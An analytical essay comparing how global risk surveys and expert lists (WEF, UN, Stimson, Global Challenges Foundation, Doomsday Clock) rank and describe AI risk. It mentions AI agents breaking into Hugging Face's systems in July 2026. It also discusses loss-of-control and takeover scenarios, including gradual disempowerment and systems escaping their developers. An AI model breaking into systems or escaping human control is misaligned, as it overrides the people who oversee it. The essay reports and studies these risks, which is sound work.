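The World Economic Forum used to have respondents rate likelihood and impact separately. In the 2020 edition, they rated each on a scale from 1 to 5 and placed weapons of mass destruction second by impact. In 2026 the nearest equivalent, biological, chemical or nuclear weapons or hazards, ranks 20th over ten years. The respondents, the wording and the state of the world all changed between the two surveys, so the fall proves little by itself. But we would expect such a fall if people now rate a terrible event lower because they think it improbable. They may treat an AI catastrophe the same way.

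### AI in the 2026 results

The AI entry is called "adverse outcomes of AI technologies". The World Economic Forum defines it as "intended or unintended negative consequences of advances in AI" and similar technologies, whether they affect people, companies, ecosystems or economies. Bad medical advice from a chatbot and a permanent takeover by machines would both fit. Each respondent gives the whole category one score at each time horizon, so readers can't tell which outcomes the respondent had in mind.

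| Risk | Share choosing it as the top risk for 2026 | Rank over two years | Rank over ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adverse outcomes of AI | 4% | 30 | 5 |
| Misinformation and disinformation | 7% | 2 | 4 |
| Cyber insecurity | 3% | 6 | 8 |
| State-based armed conflict | 14% | 5 | 12 |
| Biological, chemical or nuclear weapons or hazards | 1% | 28 | 20 |
| Infectious diseases | 1% | 27 | 22 |
| Extreme weather | 8% | 4 | 1 |
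| Biodiversity loss and ecosystem collapse | 1% | 26 | 2 |
| Critical change to Earth systems | 2% | 24 | 3 |

AI came eighth among the risks for 2026 and was new to the top ten. It received 4% of the votes, or about 50 people's votes. Geoeconomic confrontation came first, with 18%.

AI ranks eighth for 2026 but 30th for the two years to 2028, possibly because the Forum calculates the two rankings differently. The 2026 ranking counts votes for each person's greatest worry, so a risk can rank high if a few people feel strongly about it. The 2028 ranking averages scores, so everyone else's low scores count too, and the average can hide a minority who expect extreme harm. AI may divide the respondents more than most risks do.

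The World Economic Forum offers two other explanations for the low two-year rank. Respondents may think the harm from AI is still some way off, or they may see it as part of more current risks, such as armed conflict and misinformation. Another part of the survey gives the second explanation some support. The Forum showed each respondent ten randomly chosen risks and asked which other risks each one would probably trigger. Misinformation and cyber insecurity were among the risks respondents linked most closely to AI, and both are in the top ten at every horizon. The rankings of those two risks probably reflect some of the concern about AI.

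AI ranks fifth in the ten-year outlook, 25 places higher than in the two-year outlook, which is the largest rise of any risk. Its average score goes from 3.50, slightly below the middle of the scale, to 5.28. Biodiversity loss rises 24 places, and its score increases even more than AI's. The gaps between neighbouring risks are small. Geoeconomic confrontation is 19th in the ten-year outlook with a score of 4.57, only 0.71 of a point below AI.

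The Forum's ten-year list partly agrees with Ord's table. The Forum's respondents put AI well above armed conflict and the entry for weapons, and Ord puts it far above nuclear war. But the respondents put three environmental risks above AI, while Ord puts climate change far below it. Five of the top ten risks on the Forum's list are environmental.

### Regions, ages and professions

The Forum's breakdowns by age and profession add little about AI. In its commentary on the ten-year results, the Forum reports that environmental risks are top priorities for every group. It notes a few differences between groups, such as people under 30 ranking biological, chemical and nuclear weapons tenth and academics ranking armed conflict tenth, but mentions none over AI.

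Results vary more by country in the Executive Opinion Survey, a separate poll that the Forum ran between March and June 2025. More than 11,000 business leaders in 116 economies chose the five risks most likely to pose the biggest threat to their own country over the next two years. In the World Economic Forum's *Global Risks Report 2026* (2026), AI comes first in three countries and among the top five in 20. It ranks as high as fourth in South-East Asia. In Belgium it comes fifth, behind a recession, unemployment, poor health and weak public services.

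These executives were looking only two years ahead, the same period for which the main panel ranked AI 30th. The results are compatible because the executives chose threats to a single country, while the panel rated harm to the whole world. An executive who expects AI to eliminate many local office jobs could reasonably choose it without expecting a global crisis. Still, the panel's low two-year ranking doesn't mean that business people everywhere see AI as a distant problem.

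### Earlier editions

AI's ranking has hardly changed in three editions. In 2024, AI ranked 29th over two years and sixth over ten. Insurance Journal's *Extreme Weather and Misinformation Top Global Risks* (2024) described it as just behind misinformation and the environmental risks on the ten-year list. In the World Economic Forum's *Global Risks Report 2025* (2025), it ranked sixth again over ten years but slipped to 31st over two.

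The Forum's staff seem to have found that drop uncomfortable. The 2025 edition pointed out that the drop followed a year in which companies and individuals had adopted AI on a large scale, and warned against complacency. It also discussed how AI was speeding up biotechnology, with both good and bad effects.

Comparisons with editions before 2024 are less reliable because the Forum often changes its list of risks. *Global risks in 2026 and over the past 5 years* (World Economic Forum, 2026) lists the nearest 2022 equivalent to the AI entry as the broader "adverse tech advances", which ranked eighth over ten years. It was then the only technological risk in the long-term top ten. By 2026 there were three: misinformation, AI and cyber insecurity. The *Global Risks Report 2024* added seven new risks (World Economic Forum, 2024). When the Forum splits a broad risk into several narrower ones, more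 of them can reach the top ten even if people are no more worried than before.

### The chapter on AI

The 2026 edition includes a chapter called "AI at large", which covers how AI could affect jobs, society and war over the next ten years. It deals mainly with what could go wrong, and the World Economic Forum presents much of it as worst-case scenarios rather than expectations.

The discussion of jobs is the most detailed. The Forum cites one estimate that employers will create 170 million new roles by 2030 and eliminate 92 million, for a net gain of 78 million. It also cites a far more pessimistic estimate, in which AI eliminates up to half of entry-level office jobs in the United States within five years and unemployment reaches 10–20%. In the Forum's worst case, productivity and unemployment rise together. Owners and highly skilled workers get richer while everyone else falls behind,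 and cities that depend on professional work decline as old manufacturing towns did. High public debt leaves governments with little money to help.

The chapter then discusses people who no longer have work. Governments could pay them an income from AI profits, but they might still lose their sense of purpose, and long unemployment raises the risk of depression and anxiety. People who rely on AI to think for them may lose the ability to think critically. Convincing fakes could also make it impossible to agree on basic facts, since a politician could dismiss a real scandal as fabricated.

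The World Economic Forum ends this discussion by writing that "the ultimate threat to societies is a loss of control to AI systems". It describes AI agents and robots gradually taking over more of the work people do, until people have little influence over the economy, culture or government. It says this could happen even if AI improves only in small steps. It adds that if companies use AI agents to develop better agents, they may stop understanding how their own systems work, and regulators will find it harder to keep up.

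This goes further than the British government's Chronic Risks Analysis, which doesn't discuss loss of control. It resembles gradual economic disempowerment, one of the four scenarios that Ord described in 2025. But the Forum doesn't describe an AI system that deliberately seizes power, and the chapter never mentions human extinction. The Forum calls loss of control the ultimate threat but spends only two short paragraphs on it. Most of its recommendations are about retraining, education and support for people who lose their jobs. It does call for minimum safety standards, especially for military systems and those that make decisions on a large scale, and for cooperation like that on nuclear and biological weapons.

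The chapter's section on military AI comes closer to describing mass death. An automated warning system could mistake a missile test for an attack and trigger a response from the other side's AI before any leader had time to intervene. The Forum notes that some countries have begun using AI in parts of their nuclear command systems. Small groups might also use AI to design biological weapons. In these scenarios, people build, deploy or misuse the dangerous system, as in most of the harms that British officials describe.

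The Forum's staff wrote this chapter with advice from experts. The survey respondents had rated AI months earlier, using the one-sentence definition, so their score of 5.28 can't show that they agree with the chapter that loss of control is the ultimate threat. Many may have been thinking about jobs.

### Infectious disease before Covid-19

The pandemic gives the clearest test of the survey's record. In the 2020 edition, respondents ranked infectious diseases tenth by impact. The World Economic Forum reported that they ranked the failure to limit and adapt to climate change first by impact over the next ten years, and that environmental concerns dominated the list of the most likely risks. The edition came out on 15 January 2020, eight days before the lockdown of Wuhan, and didn't mention Covid-19, as Knutson (2020) noted in *The World Economic Forum on Pandemic Alert*.

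No survey completed in 2019 could have named the virus, and a risk ranked tenth on a long list was hardly neglected. Knutson pointed out that infectious disease had featured in every edition. When the 2021 edition came out, Marsh, an insurance broker that helped produce the report, said the report had highlighted pandemic risk since 2006. The World Economic Forum's *The Global Risks Report 2021* (2021) cited earlier coverage of such risks, including antibiotic resistance in 2013, Ebola in 2016, biological threats in 2019 and overstretched health systems in 2020.

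The rankings followed events more than they anticipated them. *These are the world's greatest threats in 2021* (World Economic Forum, 2021) reported that infectious diseases had jumped from tenth place to first. According to Down To Earth's *Infectious diseases bigger global threat than climate change* (2021), they had last ranked first by impact in 2006, when many people feared bird flu. By 2025 they had fallen to 27th in the ranking of risks over the next two years, where they remained in 2026.

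The danger of a new pandemic probably didn't rise and fall as sharply as its rank did. British officials still rate a pandemic among the gravest risks in their register. The Forum's respondents seem to worry most about a disease when it is already spreading. That is understandable, but it doesn't much help someone deciding whether to stockpile masks beforehand. If they treat AI the same way, its two-year rank will stay low until something goes badly wrong.

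### Swings from year to year

Other risks have moved just as abruptly. These are the two-year ranks from the last three editions.

| Risk | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adverse outcomes of AI | 29 | 31 | 30 |
| Misinformation and disinformation | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| State-based armed conflict | 5 | 3 | 5 |
| Geoeconomic confrontation | 14 | 9 | 1 |
| Economic downturn | 9 | 19 | 11 |
| Inflation | 7 | 29 | 21 |
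| Crime and illicit economic activity | 28 | 11 | 23 |
| Biological, chemical or nuclear weapons or hazards | 31 | 23 | 28 |

Some of these changes make sense. Tariffs became a much bigger threat to trade in 2025, and inflation can rise or fall sharply within two years. Crime's moves on the ten-year list are harder to explain. It went from 31st to 15th in 2025 and back to 29th in 2026, although the outlook for a decade should change slowly. This is probably partly because the scores are so close that a slight change in the average can move a risk several places.

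The insurer Zurich, which worked on the report for many years, criticizes it in *Misperceptions of Risk*. Zurich argues that perceptions of risk sometimes catch up with the evidence, as they have on climate change, and sometimes diverge from it, as they have on epidemics and weapons of mass destruction. Zurich's own indicators for epidemics, armed conflict and climate change vary much less over time than those for economic risks. It recommends looking at the data behind each risk, particularly data on its likelihood and its connections with other risks. That advice is easier to follow for epidemics, which have a long history, than for the more extreme dangers of AI.

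The World Economic Forum describes economic risks as erratic. Looking back over 20 editions, it also found that perceptions of long-term technological risks had been among the most volatile. It thought this was partly because the technological risks now on its list are new, but also took it as a warning that technology might bring unexpected dangers. In 2006 the technological category included nanotechnology and electromagnetic fields. Perceptions of AI have been steady by comparison since 2024, though three editions are too few to show whether this will last.

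The Forum's general reply to complaints about accuracy is that the report "does not offer predictions", as Saadia Zahidi, a managing director, writes in the preface to the 2026 edition. She says it presents a range of possible futures so that leaders can prevent or manage them. That description fits the chapter on AI, which consists of scenarios without probabilities.

The reply is less convincing for the survey. Choosing the risk most likely to cause a global crisis in 2026 is a prediction, and the Forum says in its summary of the method that it asks respondents to "predict" how the global outlook will change. The severity scores can't be checked against events, because the Forum never specifies what would have to happen for a 5.28 to be too high or too low. In 2036, readers will be able to see whether AI did great harm, but not whether respondents were right to rank it fifth on the ten-year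 list.

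## The UN Global Risk Report and two smaller expert lists

The United Nations also surveys people about global risks and how ready international institutions are for each. António Guterres, the secretary-general, proposed the Global Risk Report in 2021. For the second edition, published on 15 September 2026, the United Nations surveyed 1,300 people in 155 countries from governments, business, universities, campaign groups and its own staff. They answered between 19 February and 24 April, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN survey shows rising fears of major war* (2026), so the results can't reflect anything AI systems did after that.

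### How the UN scores a risk

The United Nations (2024) explains its method in detail in the first edition, for which it kept 1,111 responses. Staff collected more than 100 risks from over 40 published reports. Researchers at the University of Denver estimated how likely each was to occur by 2050 and how much harm it would do. After consulting specialists from its agencies, the UN settled on 28 risks, and the 2026 edition also has 28.

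Respondents rated each risk from 1 to 7 on how likely it was to harm a large part of humanity by 2050, and on how severe the effects would be if it happened. These two ratings are clearer than the World Economic Forum's single severity rating.

The UN combines the two ratings into one score for importance. It seems to multiply them, since the highest possible product is 49 and the 2024 scores run from 23.4 to 37.2. Multiplying pushes unlikely but extreme hazards down the list. Suppose a respondent thinks there is a one in ten chance that AI systems seize control of the world by 2050. On a scale where 1 means "extremely unlikely" and 4 means "neither likely nor unlikely", they might rate its likelihood as 2. Even with a 7 for severity, the score would be only 14, far below the lowest score on the list, which is 23.4 for the risk covering asteroid impacts and solar storms.

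The same respondent would probably give AI a much higher score in the actual survey, because the entry covers far more than a takeover. It includes any harm, "intentional or unintentional", that progress in AI and related technologies causes to societies or ecosystems. The UN's examples are inequality, bias, conflict and misinformation, and all four were already happening in 2024. AI's place in the ranking may therefore reflect these familiar harms more than the scenarios that worry Ord.

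The UN report also has separate entries for cybersecurity, misinformation and "technology-driven power concentration", which includes the control private companies can gain over resources and people. Ord's 2025 list of scenarios included a seizure of power by people who control an AI system. A respondent who feared that could reasonably have expressed the concern under power concentration and given AI itself a moderate score.

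### AI's rank in 2024 and 2026

AI ranked 17th of the 28 risks for importance in the first edition (2024), one place below weapons of mass destruction. By 2026 it had risen five places to 12th, according to *대규모 전쟁 위험, 2년 새 ‘급등’…임박도 16계단 올라 5위* (2026), an article in the South Korean daily Segye Ilbo. *तिसऱ्या महायुद्धाची भीती वाढतेय; युद्धापेक्षाही जगासमोर कोणते मोठे संकट?* (2026), in the Indian newspaper Sakal, puts it 11th. Twelfth is more likely to be right, because it matches the reported five-place rise from 17th.

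| Risk | Importance rank, 2024 | Importance rank, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Inaction on climate change | 1 | 1 |
| Misinformation and disinformation | 3 | 2 |
| Geopolitical tensions | 7 | 3 |
| Large-scale war | 10 | 4 |
| Biodiversity decline | 6 | 10 |
| AI and frontier technologies | 17 | 12 |
| Biorisks | 11 | 19 |
| New pandemic | 12 | 20 |

In 2024 only 1.8 points separated the risks in 10th and 19th place, on a scale that goes up to 49, so a small change of opinion could move a risk five places. This rise probably wasn't due only to close scores, though, because the United Nations says that concerns about AI and frontier technologies, including the concentration of power, "rose sharply".

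In 2024 AI was in the top ten in two of the seven regions, Eastern and South-Eastern Asia and North Africa and Western Asia, which had only 90 and 71 respondents. allAfrica's *World Fears Major War More Than Any Other Global Risk* (2026) reported that by 2026 AI-related risks had also entered the top ten in Europe and North America, the region that supplied 46% of respondents in 2024. If the 2026 sample was similar, a change of opinion there would have affected AI's overall rank more than a change anywhere else. In Eastern and South-Eastern Asia, where AI already ranked high, respondents had become more worried about it and about the growing power of technology companies.

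In the first edition, 42% of respondents expected AI to seriously harm a large part of humanity between 2025 and 2031, the highest share for any risk in that period. This is compatible with the Forum's results, in which AI ranks much higher over ten years than over two.

Large-scale war rose more than AI, though some coverage exaggerated war's ranking. The allAfrica headline put war above every other risk, but the article reported that inaction on climate change was still rated the most important. Xinhua's *Fear for major war grows sharply as imminent global risk* (2026) explains that war's widely reported rise of 16 places was in imminence, or how soon respondents expect a risk to do serious harm. War now ranks fifth on that measure, and 36% of respondents expect its effects within a year.

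Pandemics, by contrast, fell in the rankings. In 2024 they or other biological risks were in the top ten in Eastern and South-Eastern Asia, Latin America and the Caribbean, and Sub-Saharan Africa. Two years later they were not in the top ten in any region. The United Nations says attention has shifted in the six years since Covid-19. The Forum's rankings for infectious disease followed the same pattern.

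This fall is a reason to doubt that the ranking tracks danger. The UN's definition of biorisks includes deliberate outbreaks, and both British officials and the Forum have warned that AI could help people design biological weapons. Respondents became more worried about AI but less worried about one of its most lethal possible uses. Some may have counted such weapons under weapons of mass destruction, which entered the top ten in three regions. The UN cautions that environmental risks that move down the list may have become less visible without becoming less dangerous. The same caution applies to pandemics, and AI's rise could partly reflect how much more people hear about it.

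### What the preparedness question adds

The preparedness question is about multilateral institutions, the bodies that many states run together, such as the UN and its agencies. For the first edition, the United Nations asked each respondent about five randomly chosen risks, so roughly 200 people judged each one. They rated from 1 to 7 how well the institutions could identify the risk before it became a serious threat, reduce its likelihood, and limit the damage if it happened. The preparedness score is the average of these three ratings.

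| Risk, 2024 edition | Identifying it | Reducing its likelihood | Limiting the damage | Preparedness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inaction on climate change | 5.5 | 4.6 | 4.4 | 4.8 |
| Weapons of mass destruction | 4.8 | 4.1 | 3.8 | 4.2 |
| New pandemic | 4.3 | 4.0 | 4.2 | 4.2 |
| AI and frontier technologies | 4.2 | 4.0 | 4.1 | 4.1 |
| Technology-driven power concentration | 4.4 | 3.9 | 4.0 | 4.1 |
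| Cybersecurity breakdown | 4.1 | 3.7 | 3.9 | 3.9 |
| Average of all 28 risks | 4.7 | 4.1 | 4.1 | 4.3 |

AI came eighth from the bottom, and nearly all of its shortfall is in the first column, because respondents thought international institutions were noticeably worse at foreseeing harm from AI than harm from the average risk. They thought institutions were about as able to reduce or limit harm from AI as from the average risk. This result suggests a fairly specific remedy that a single severity score couldn't have, such as better monitoring of what AI systems can do and how people are using them.

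Asking about preparedness can also change which risks get attention. A ranking by severity alone would direct most attention to climate change, which respondents considered the most important risk but also the one institutions were best prepared for. AI ranked only 17th for importance, but the UN included it among 11 "global vulnerabilities", its term for risks that respondents consider important and that institutions are poorly prepared for. The preparedness score therefore gives some of the information about neglected risks that MichaelA noted was missing from Ord's table.

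The scores don't fully explain why the UN chose those 11 risks. Respondents gave the spread of terrorist groups, criminal groups and other non-state actors the same importance score as power concentration (30.8), and rated institutions less prepared for non-state actors (3.9, against 4.1 for power concentration). Yet the UN included power concentration and left out non-state actors. Its staff presumably used some judgement in grouping the risks, and AI, with an importance score of 31.0, was close enough to the boundary for that judgement to affect which group it went in.

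Including AI on the list led to little action on it. Guterres ended the first edition with three commitments: a task team on misinformation, procedures for responding to complex global shocks, and a second report. The four scenarios to 2050 don't include a disaster caused by AI either. In the worst one, ice shelves collapse, and only the countries and companies with AI and satellite data manage to protect their people.

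By 2026 AI had fallen from 21st to 24th for preparedness, where 28th is the worst. Among other technological risks, power concentration ranked 22nd, cybersecurity 26th and geoengineering disasters 27th, according to Xinhua. Respondents considered institutions less prepared for technological risks than for any other category. They thought institutions were better at detecting risks than at reducing them, and 86% said funding for prevention was inadequate, Hürriyet Daily News reported. Diario Co Latino's *Alertan sobre riesgo de una guerra a gran escala* (2026) adds that respondents saw a lack of shared data as one of the main obstacles.

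These are still opinions, and the question leaves out the companies that build AI systems and national bodies such as Britain's AI Security Institute. It also doesn't specify which AI harm the institutions should be ready for, though a body that could help governments deal with biased software might be useless against a system that had escaped human control. Respondents rated institutions best prepared for "inaction on climate change", a risk that consists largely of governments failing to act, yet 70% of them said it was already happening. This suggests that they gave credit for treaties and conferences more than for success.

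### The Stimson Center's ten risks for 2026

The Stimson Center, an American foreign policy think tank, publishes a much shorter list, *Top 10 Global Risks*, which first appeared in the magazine *Foreign Policy*. For the 2026 edition, the forecasters drew on their experience at the National Intelligence Council, which prepares long-range assessments for the United States government. They give each risk a probability and state medium to high confidence in all ten. As in the British register, confidence refers to the quality of the evidence, so a forecaster can be highly confident that a risk is unlikely.

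AI is the ninth of the ten entries, titled "The Great Disruptor", though the forecasters don't say that the order is a ranking. The entry begins with jobs, citing chief executives who warn that AI could replace half of American office workers. It then discusses the opposite worry, that AI will achieve much less than its developers have promised. Technology companies have borrowed heavily to build data centres, few businesses report a return on their AI projects, and a collapse in share prices could be worse than the dot-com crash of 2000. The forecasters also discuss electricity shortages and the possibility that much of the developing world will adopt China's cheaper models.

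The last sentence of the entry is about human extinction. The forecasters attribute the concern to the founders of AI companies without saying whether they share it.

This entry combines several outcomes, some of which make others less likely, so a reader can't tell which one the probability is for. For example, if AI replaces half of all office workers, investors may well get their money back. If the bubble bursts because the technology disappoints, fewer people will lose their jobs to it. The probability also can't be used as an estimate of extinction to compare with Ord's 1 in 10.

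AI also appears in three of the other entries. According to the entry on the American economy, AI accounts for 40% of the country's growth and 80% of the rise in its stock market, and a crash could destroy $35 trillion of household wealth. The entry on nuclear weapons lists AI, cyber attacks and anti-satellite weapons as new vulnerabilities for nuclear powers. The entry on young people's protests describes AI as a threat to jobs in poor countries. So the forecasters treat AI mainly as an economic problem. They list the one military danger they connect with it under nuclear weapons, much as British officials list AI-assisted attacks under the weapon used.

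This is partly because the forecasters were writing in late 2025 about what might go wrong in 2026, and a stock market crash is more plausible in a single year than a machine takeover. They also doubted the technology, citing experts who thought AI models break down on complex tasks, a view that already looks dated.

### The Global Challenges Foundation's report

The Global Challenges Foundation is a Swedish organisation that the financial analyst László Szombatfalvy founded in 2012 to work on the largest threats to humanity. Its *Global Catastrophic Risks 2026* (2026) has five numbered entries: catastrophic climate change, ecological collapse, weapons of mass destruction, AI in military decision-making, and asteroids. It gives no scores or probabilities. Each entry has a short overview of the danger and the rules that govern it, followed by an article in which a specialist proposes ways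 forward.

Of all these assessments, this one is closest to Ord's in subject, but it defines AI risk the most narrowly. The entry's title excludes lost jobs and biased software, which dominate the broader surveys, but it also excludes civilian systems that escape their developers' control.

The most likely reason is the foundation's interest in international rules. In the foreword, its strategic advisor calls for a "paradigm shift in international cooperation" and describes an arms race in autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without a human decision. She considers a legally binding agreement on them urgent but difficult to achieve. Military AI suits such a report because states buy and use the weapons and can sign a treaty to limit them, as they have with nuclear arms. It is less clear who would negotiate over a commercial system that develops its own goals.

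The choice of author fits this explanation. Denise Garcia, who wrote the article on AI, is a professor of political science and international affairs at Northeastern University and sits on a global commission on the responsible use of AI in the military. Her article is subtitled "The global governance challenge".

The foundation describes its five entries as today's most threatening catastrophic risks to human life, but it can't have chosen them by probability alone. It gives asteroids their own entry but not pandemics, although Ord considers engineered pandemics far more dangerous. Like military AI, asteroids are a risk that governments can deal with properly only by working together. An official from the UN's Office for Outer Space Affairs wrote the article on asteroids.

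## The Doomsday Clock

The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists combines nuclear war, climate change, biological threats and new technologies, including AI, into one setting of the Doomsday Clock, whereas the Global Challenges Foundation gives each of its hazards a separate entry. On 27 January 2026 the Bulletin's experts set the Clock at 85 seconds to midnight, the closest it has ever been. They chose that time by judgement, without a formula, and attached no probability to it.

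### How the Bulletin sets the Clock

The Clock first appeared in 1947 on the cover of the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' magazine, set at seven minutes to midnight. In The Walrus' *The Doomsday Clock*, Rachel Bronson, then the Bulletin's president, said that the magazine's editor, Eugene Rabinowitch, originally set the time himself after talking to advisers. A board took over after he died in 1973. According to the Bulletin's *Science and Security Board*, the organisation divided its board of directors in 2008 into a Governing Board and a Science and Security Board, which now sets the Clock.

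The members of the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' Science and Security Board specialise in nuclear risk, climate change and "disruptive technologies", which include AI, disinformation and weapons in space. They consult a Board of Sponsors, which had eight Nobel laureates when the Bulletin published *It is now 85 seconds to midnight* (2026). Rachel Bronson, a former president of the Bulletin, said that the members judge whether humanity is safer or at greater risk than in previous years. Many of them use data and computer models in their own research, but they don't use a model to calculate the Clock's time.

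The Bulletin normally announces the Clock's setting in January. Bronson said it could move the hands at any point, but chose not to when Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, because the board had already allowed for the rising tension. In January 2023 it moved them ten seconds closer to midnight, mainly because of the war.

A minute on the Clock doesn't represent a fixed amount of risk. The Clock stood at 17 minutes at the end of the Cold War, twelve times as far from midnight as it is now, but this doesn't show that the danger has grown twelvefold.

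The Bulletin also describes midnight in different ways. The board wrote in *Closer than ever* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2025) that the Clock was the closest it had ever been to "catastrophe". Dombovari's press release for the same announcement, *Doomsday Clock set at 89 seconds to midnight* (2025), has "closest ever to human extinction" in its headline. Ord's low figure for nuclear war depends on the difference between catastrophe and extinction.

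### From nuclear weapons to AI

For its first sixty years, the Clock was mainly about nuclear weapons. Bronson said that the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists didn't formally focus on climate change until 2007, and that arms control agreements had tended to move the hands back. The largest change came in 1991, when governments were seriously committed to building fewer nuclear weapons. The Bulletin later paid more attention to emerging technologies and disinformation. Even so, its president wrote in *It is 2 minutes to midnight* (2018) that the nuclear landscape took "center stage" that year.

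By 2022 the Bulletin had moved the Clock's hands 24 times, 16 of them forward, and the Clock had stood at 100 seconds to midnight since 2020. The board has since moved it forward three more times, and AI has become a regular subject of its statements.

| Statement | Time to midnight | AI as an existential danger | Requests to governments about AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2023 | 90 seconds | No mention in the main text | None in the main text |
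| January 2024 | 90 seconds | "Highly contested" among experts | Expand global efforts to govern AI |
| January 2025 | 89 seconds | "Highly speculative" for AI on its own | Agree which uses need common rules, then agree the rules |
| January 2026 | 85 seconds | In a list of "apocalyptic dangers", with no takeover scenario | Make AI-designed bioweapons less likely; agree guidelines for military AI |

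### AI in the statements from 2023 to 2025

The board published its January 2023 statement less than two months after ChatGPT's release. The main text, the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *A time of unprecedented danger* (2023), is almost entirely about the war in Ukraine and its effects, and doesn't mention AI. The press release, the Bulletin's *Doomsday Clock set at 90 seconds to midnight* (2023), doesn't mention AI either. Its points about technology concern disinformation, Chinese surveillance and Russian threats to satellites.

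A year later, the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *A moment of historic danger* (2024) put AI first among the disruptive technologies. The board described the dramatic advance of generative AI as the most significant development in the field. It reported that some respected experts were worried about existential risks, while others thought such risks highly speculative and a distraction from harm that AI was already doing. The board called the question "highly contested" and didn't take a side.

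In the board's view, AI could become physically dangerous only if it were linked to devices that can change the physical world. If someone connected the nuclear launch button to ChatGPT, for example, humanity would face an existential threat, but the board attributed that threat to the nuclear weapons and not to AI. The board also described a laboratory in which robots had used the output of language models to create new materials. It warned that "bad human decisions" to put AI in control of important physical systems could threaten humanity's existence.

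The launch-button example is the closest any of the four statements comes to loss of control. But in the board's scenario, people choose to hand a dangerous system over to AI, so they can prevent the disaster by refusing. In Ord's main scenario, an AI system takes control that nobody meant to give it. The launch-button example also affects how much danger a reader attributes to AI, because by the board's reasoning, a nuclear war started by an AI system would count as a nuclear danger.

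In 2024 the board was also concerned about autonomous weapons, surveillance by authoritarian governments and the power of a few technology companies. It thought AI-generated disinformation might prevent the world from dealing with nuclear war, pandemics and climate change. The board called on governments to expand their efforts at global governance of AI, and welcomed some first steps, including the declaration from Britain's AI summit. Governments would next have to agree on which areas needed common rules, such as the military and biotechnology, and then on the rules.

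The clock stayed at 90 seconds to midnight. In the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Doomsday Clock remains at 90 seconds to midnight* (2024), Jerry Brown, a former governor of California and the Bulletin's executive chair, was less cautious about AI than the board had been. He said leaders were steering the world towards catastrophe, and listed AI as part of it, along with nuclear bombs, carbon emissions and dangerous pathogens.

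In 2025 the board became more openly sceptical about the AI systems of the time and more openly worried about their successors. It called the possibility that large language models could be an existential threat on their own "highly speculative", a phrase it had attributed to some of the experts the year before. In the same sentence it added that the potential dangers, "existential or otherwise", would increase with each generation of models.

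The board also widened its condition about physical harm, so that AI could be dangerous through a link to a device or through "decisions that humans make about that world". This small addition removes most of the reassurance, because it's hard to think of a serious AI scenario that the condition still excludes. A chatbot could meet it without controlling a machine, by persuading an officer to order an attack or by giving a terrorist accurate instructions.

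Much of the 2025 passage is about weapons. The board cited reports of AI in targeting systems in Ukraine and of an Israeli system that drew up target lists in Gaza. It also noted Russia's public plans to use AI in nuclear command and control, the arrangements through which leaders receive warnings of an attack and give orders to launch. The head of the US Strategic Command had said that a human would always make the final decision but that AI might help inform it. Dombovari reported that Herb Lin, a board member who studies cyber policy at Stanford, asked in the press release whether AI should support such decisions at all.

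The board wrote that AI had increased the risk of terrorists or countries designing biological weapons for which no countermeasures exist. It said governments were reluctant to restrict AI in biological research because they feared missing important discoveries. Yet none of the five measures it recommended against biological threats dealt with AI.

### The 2026 statement

In the opening paragraph of its latest statement, the board listed "the potential threat of artificial intelligence" with nuclear war, climate change, the misuse of biotechnology and "other apocalyptic dangers", and in the next sentence it called them existential risks. Taken literally, this is stronger than anything it had written about AI before. But the board didn't describe any way in which an AI system might end civilisation by itself.

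The fullest discussion of AI is on the disruptive technologies page of the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *It is now 85 seconds to midnight* (2026). It begins with the use of large language models in "critical processes" despite their tendency to "hallucinate", or present false information as fact. The board gives no example, but a model summarising patients' records for a hospital might leave out an allergy. In cases like this, AI is dangerous because it isn't good enough for the job, whereas takeover scenarios depend on AI systems so capable that people can't stop them.

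The board considers military uses of AI such as logistics fairly harmless. It worries more about decisions to use weapons, especially nuclear ones. It says that depending too much on "black-box" systems, whose workings people can't inspect, could be a serious danger even with a human involved. An officer with only a few minutes to assess a missile warning might have little choice but to trust the system.

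By 2026 the board had become more confident that AI disinformation would do harm. In 2025 it wrote that AI's distortion of public information "may be an important factor" in preventing the world from dealing with urgent threats, and in 2026 that it "will likely remain an important obstacle". The board also wrote in 2025 that language models and deepfakes, which are convincing fake videos, "could have" serious effects, and in 2026 that they "will have" such effects unless someone introduces controls. It accused Russia and China of spreading deepfakes, and President Trump of sharing AI-generated videos that promoted a medical conspiracy theory.

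The page has only one sentence on AI and biological threats, about some researchers' fear that people will use AI to design new pathogens. The board gives a stronger warning in the main statement, where it describes AI-aided design of pathogens "to which humans have no effective defenses". This is the deadliest use of AI that the board discusses, and it places the passage among the biological dangers.

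The board no longer discussed whether AI could be an existential threat on its own, or whether it needed a physical link to do harm. It didn't mention loss of control or human extinction through AI. It again referred to a public debate, but about "potential risks" rather than the existential risks it had written about in 2024 and 2025.

The board complained about weak rules for AI, not about machines escaping human control, but news coverage may have given some readers a different impression. The subheading of The Independent's *Doomsday Clock closer to midnight than ever before* named "out-of-control AI" as one way the apocalypse could come. PBS's *'Doomsday Clock' ticks closer to midnight* (2026) was closer to the board's statement, reporting concern about the growing use of AI "without adequate controls".

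Two of the board's four recommendations in 2026 deal with AI. One asks the international community to cooperate to make AI-designed biological weapons less likely, and the other asks the United States, Russia and China to discuss guidelines for military AI, particularly in nuclear command and control. The board also criticises the Trump administration for revoking an earlier executive order on AI safety. The two recommendations are more specific than the general call for governance in 2024, but neither covers how companies should test their most capable systems or what to do if one escaped its developer's control.

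The board wrote this before AI agents broke into Hugging Face's computer systems in July 2026. In September, the Bulletin's website still showed the clock at 85 seconds to midnight. The unchanged clock is only weak evidence that the board thought the incident unimportant, since the board had also waited until the following January to respond to the invasion of Ukraine.

### Why the Clock gives no rank for AI

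The board announces a single time for all the threats together, so readers can't tell how much AI contributes to it. To show this, the board would need to publish a separate figure for each threat.

UChicago News' *Doomsday Clock ticks down to 85 seconds to midnight in 2026* (2026) reported that the Bulletin had cited in particular the approaching end of New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear arsenals, so nuclear risk probably accounted for much of the four-second change. But the board judges each year against earlier ones, so a move reflects changes in danger more than its size. A threat that was already extreme and stayed the same would give the board no reason to move the hands.

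The 2024 decision is equally hard to interpret. The board described a dramatic advance in AI but left the Clock at 90 seconds to midnight. It may have thought that AI mattered too little to justify moving the Clock by even a second, that good news elsewhere balanced the bad, or that the existing setting was already alarming enough.

### What the order, length and wording suggest

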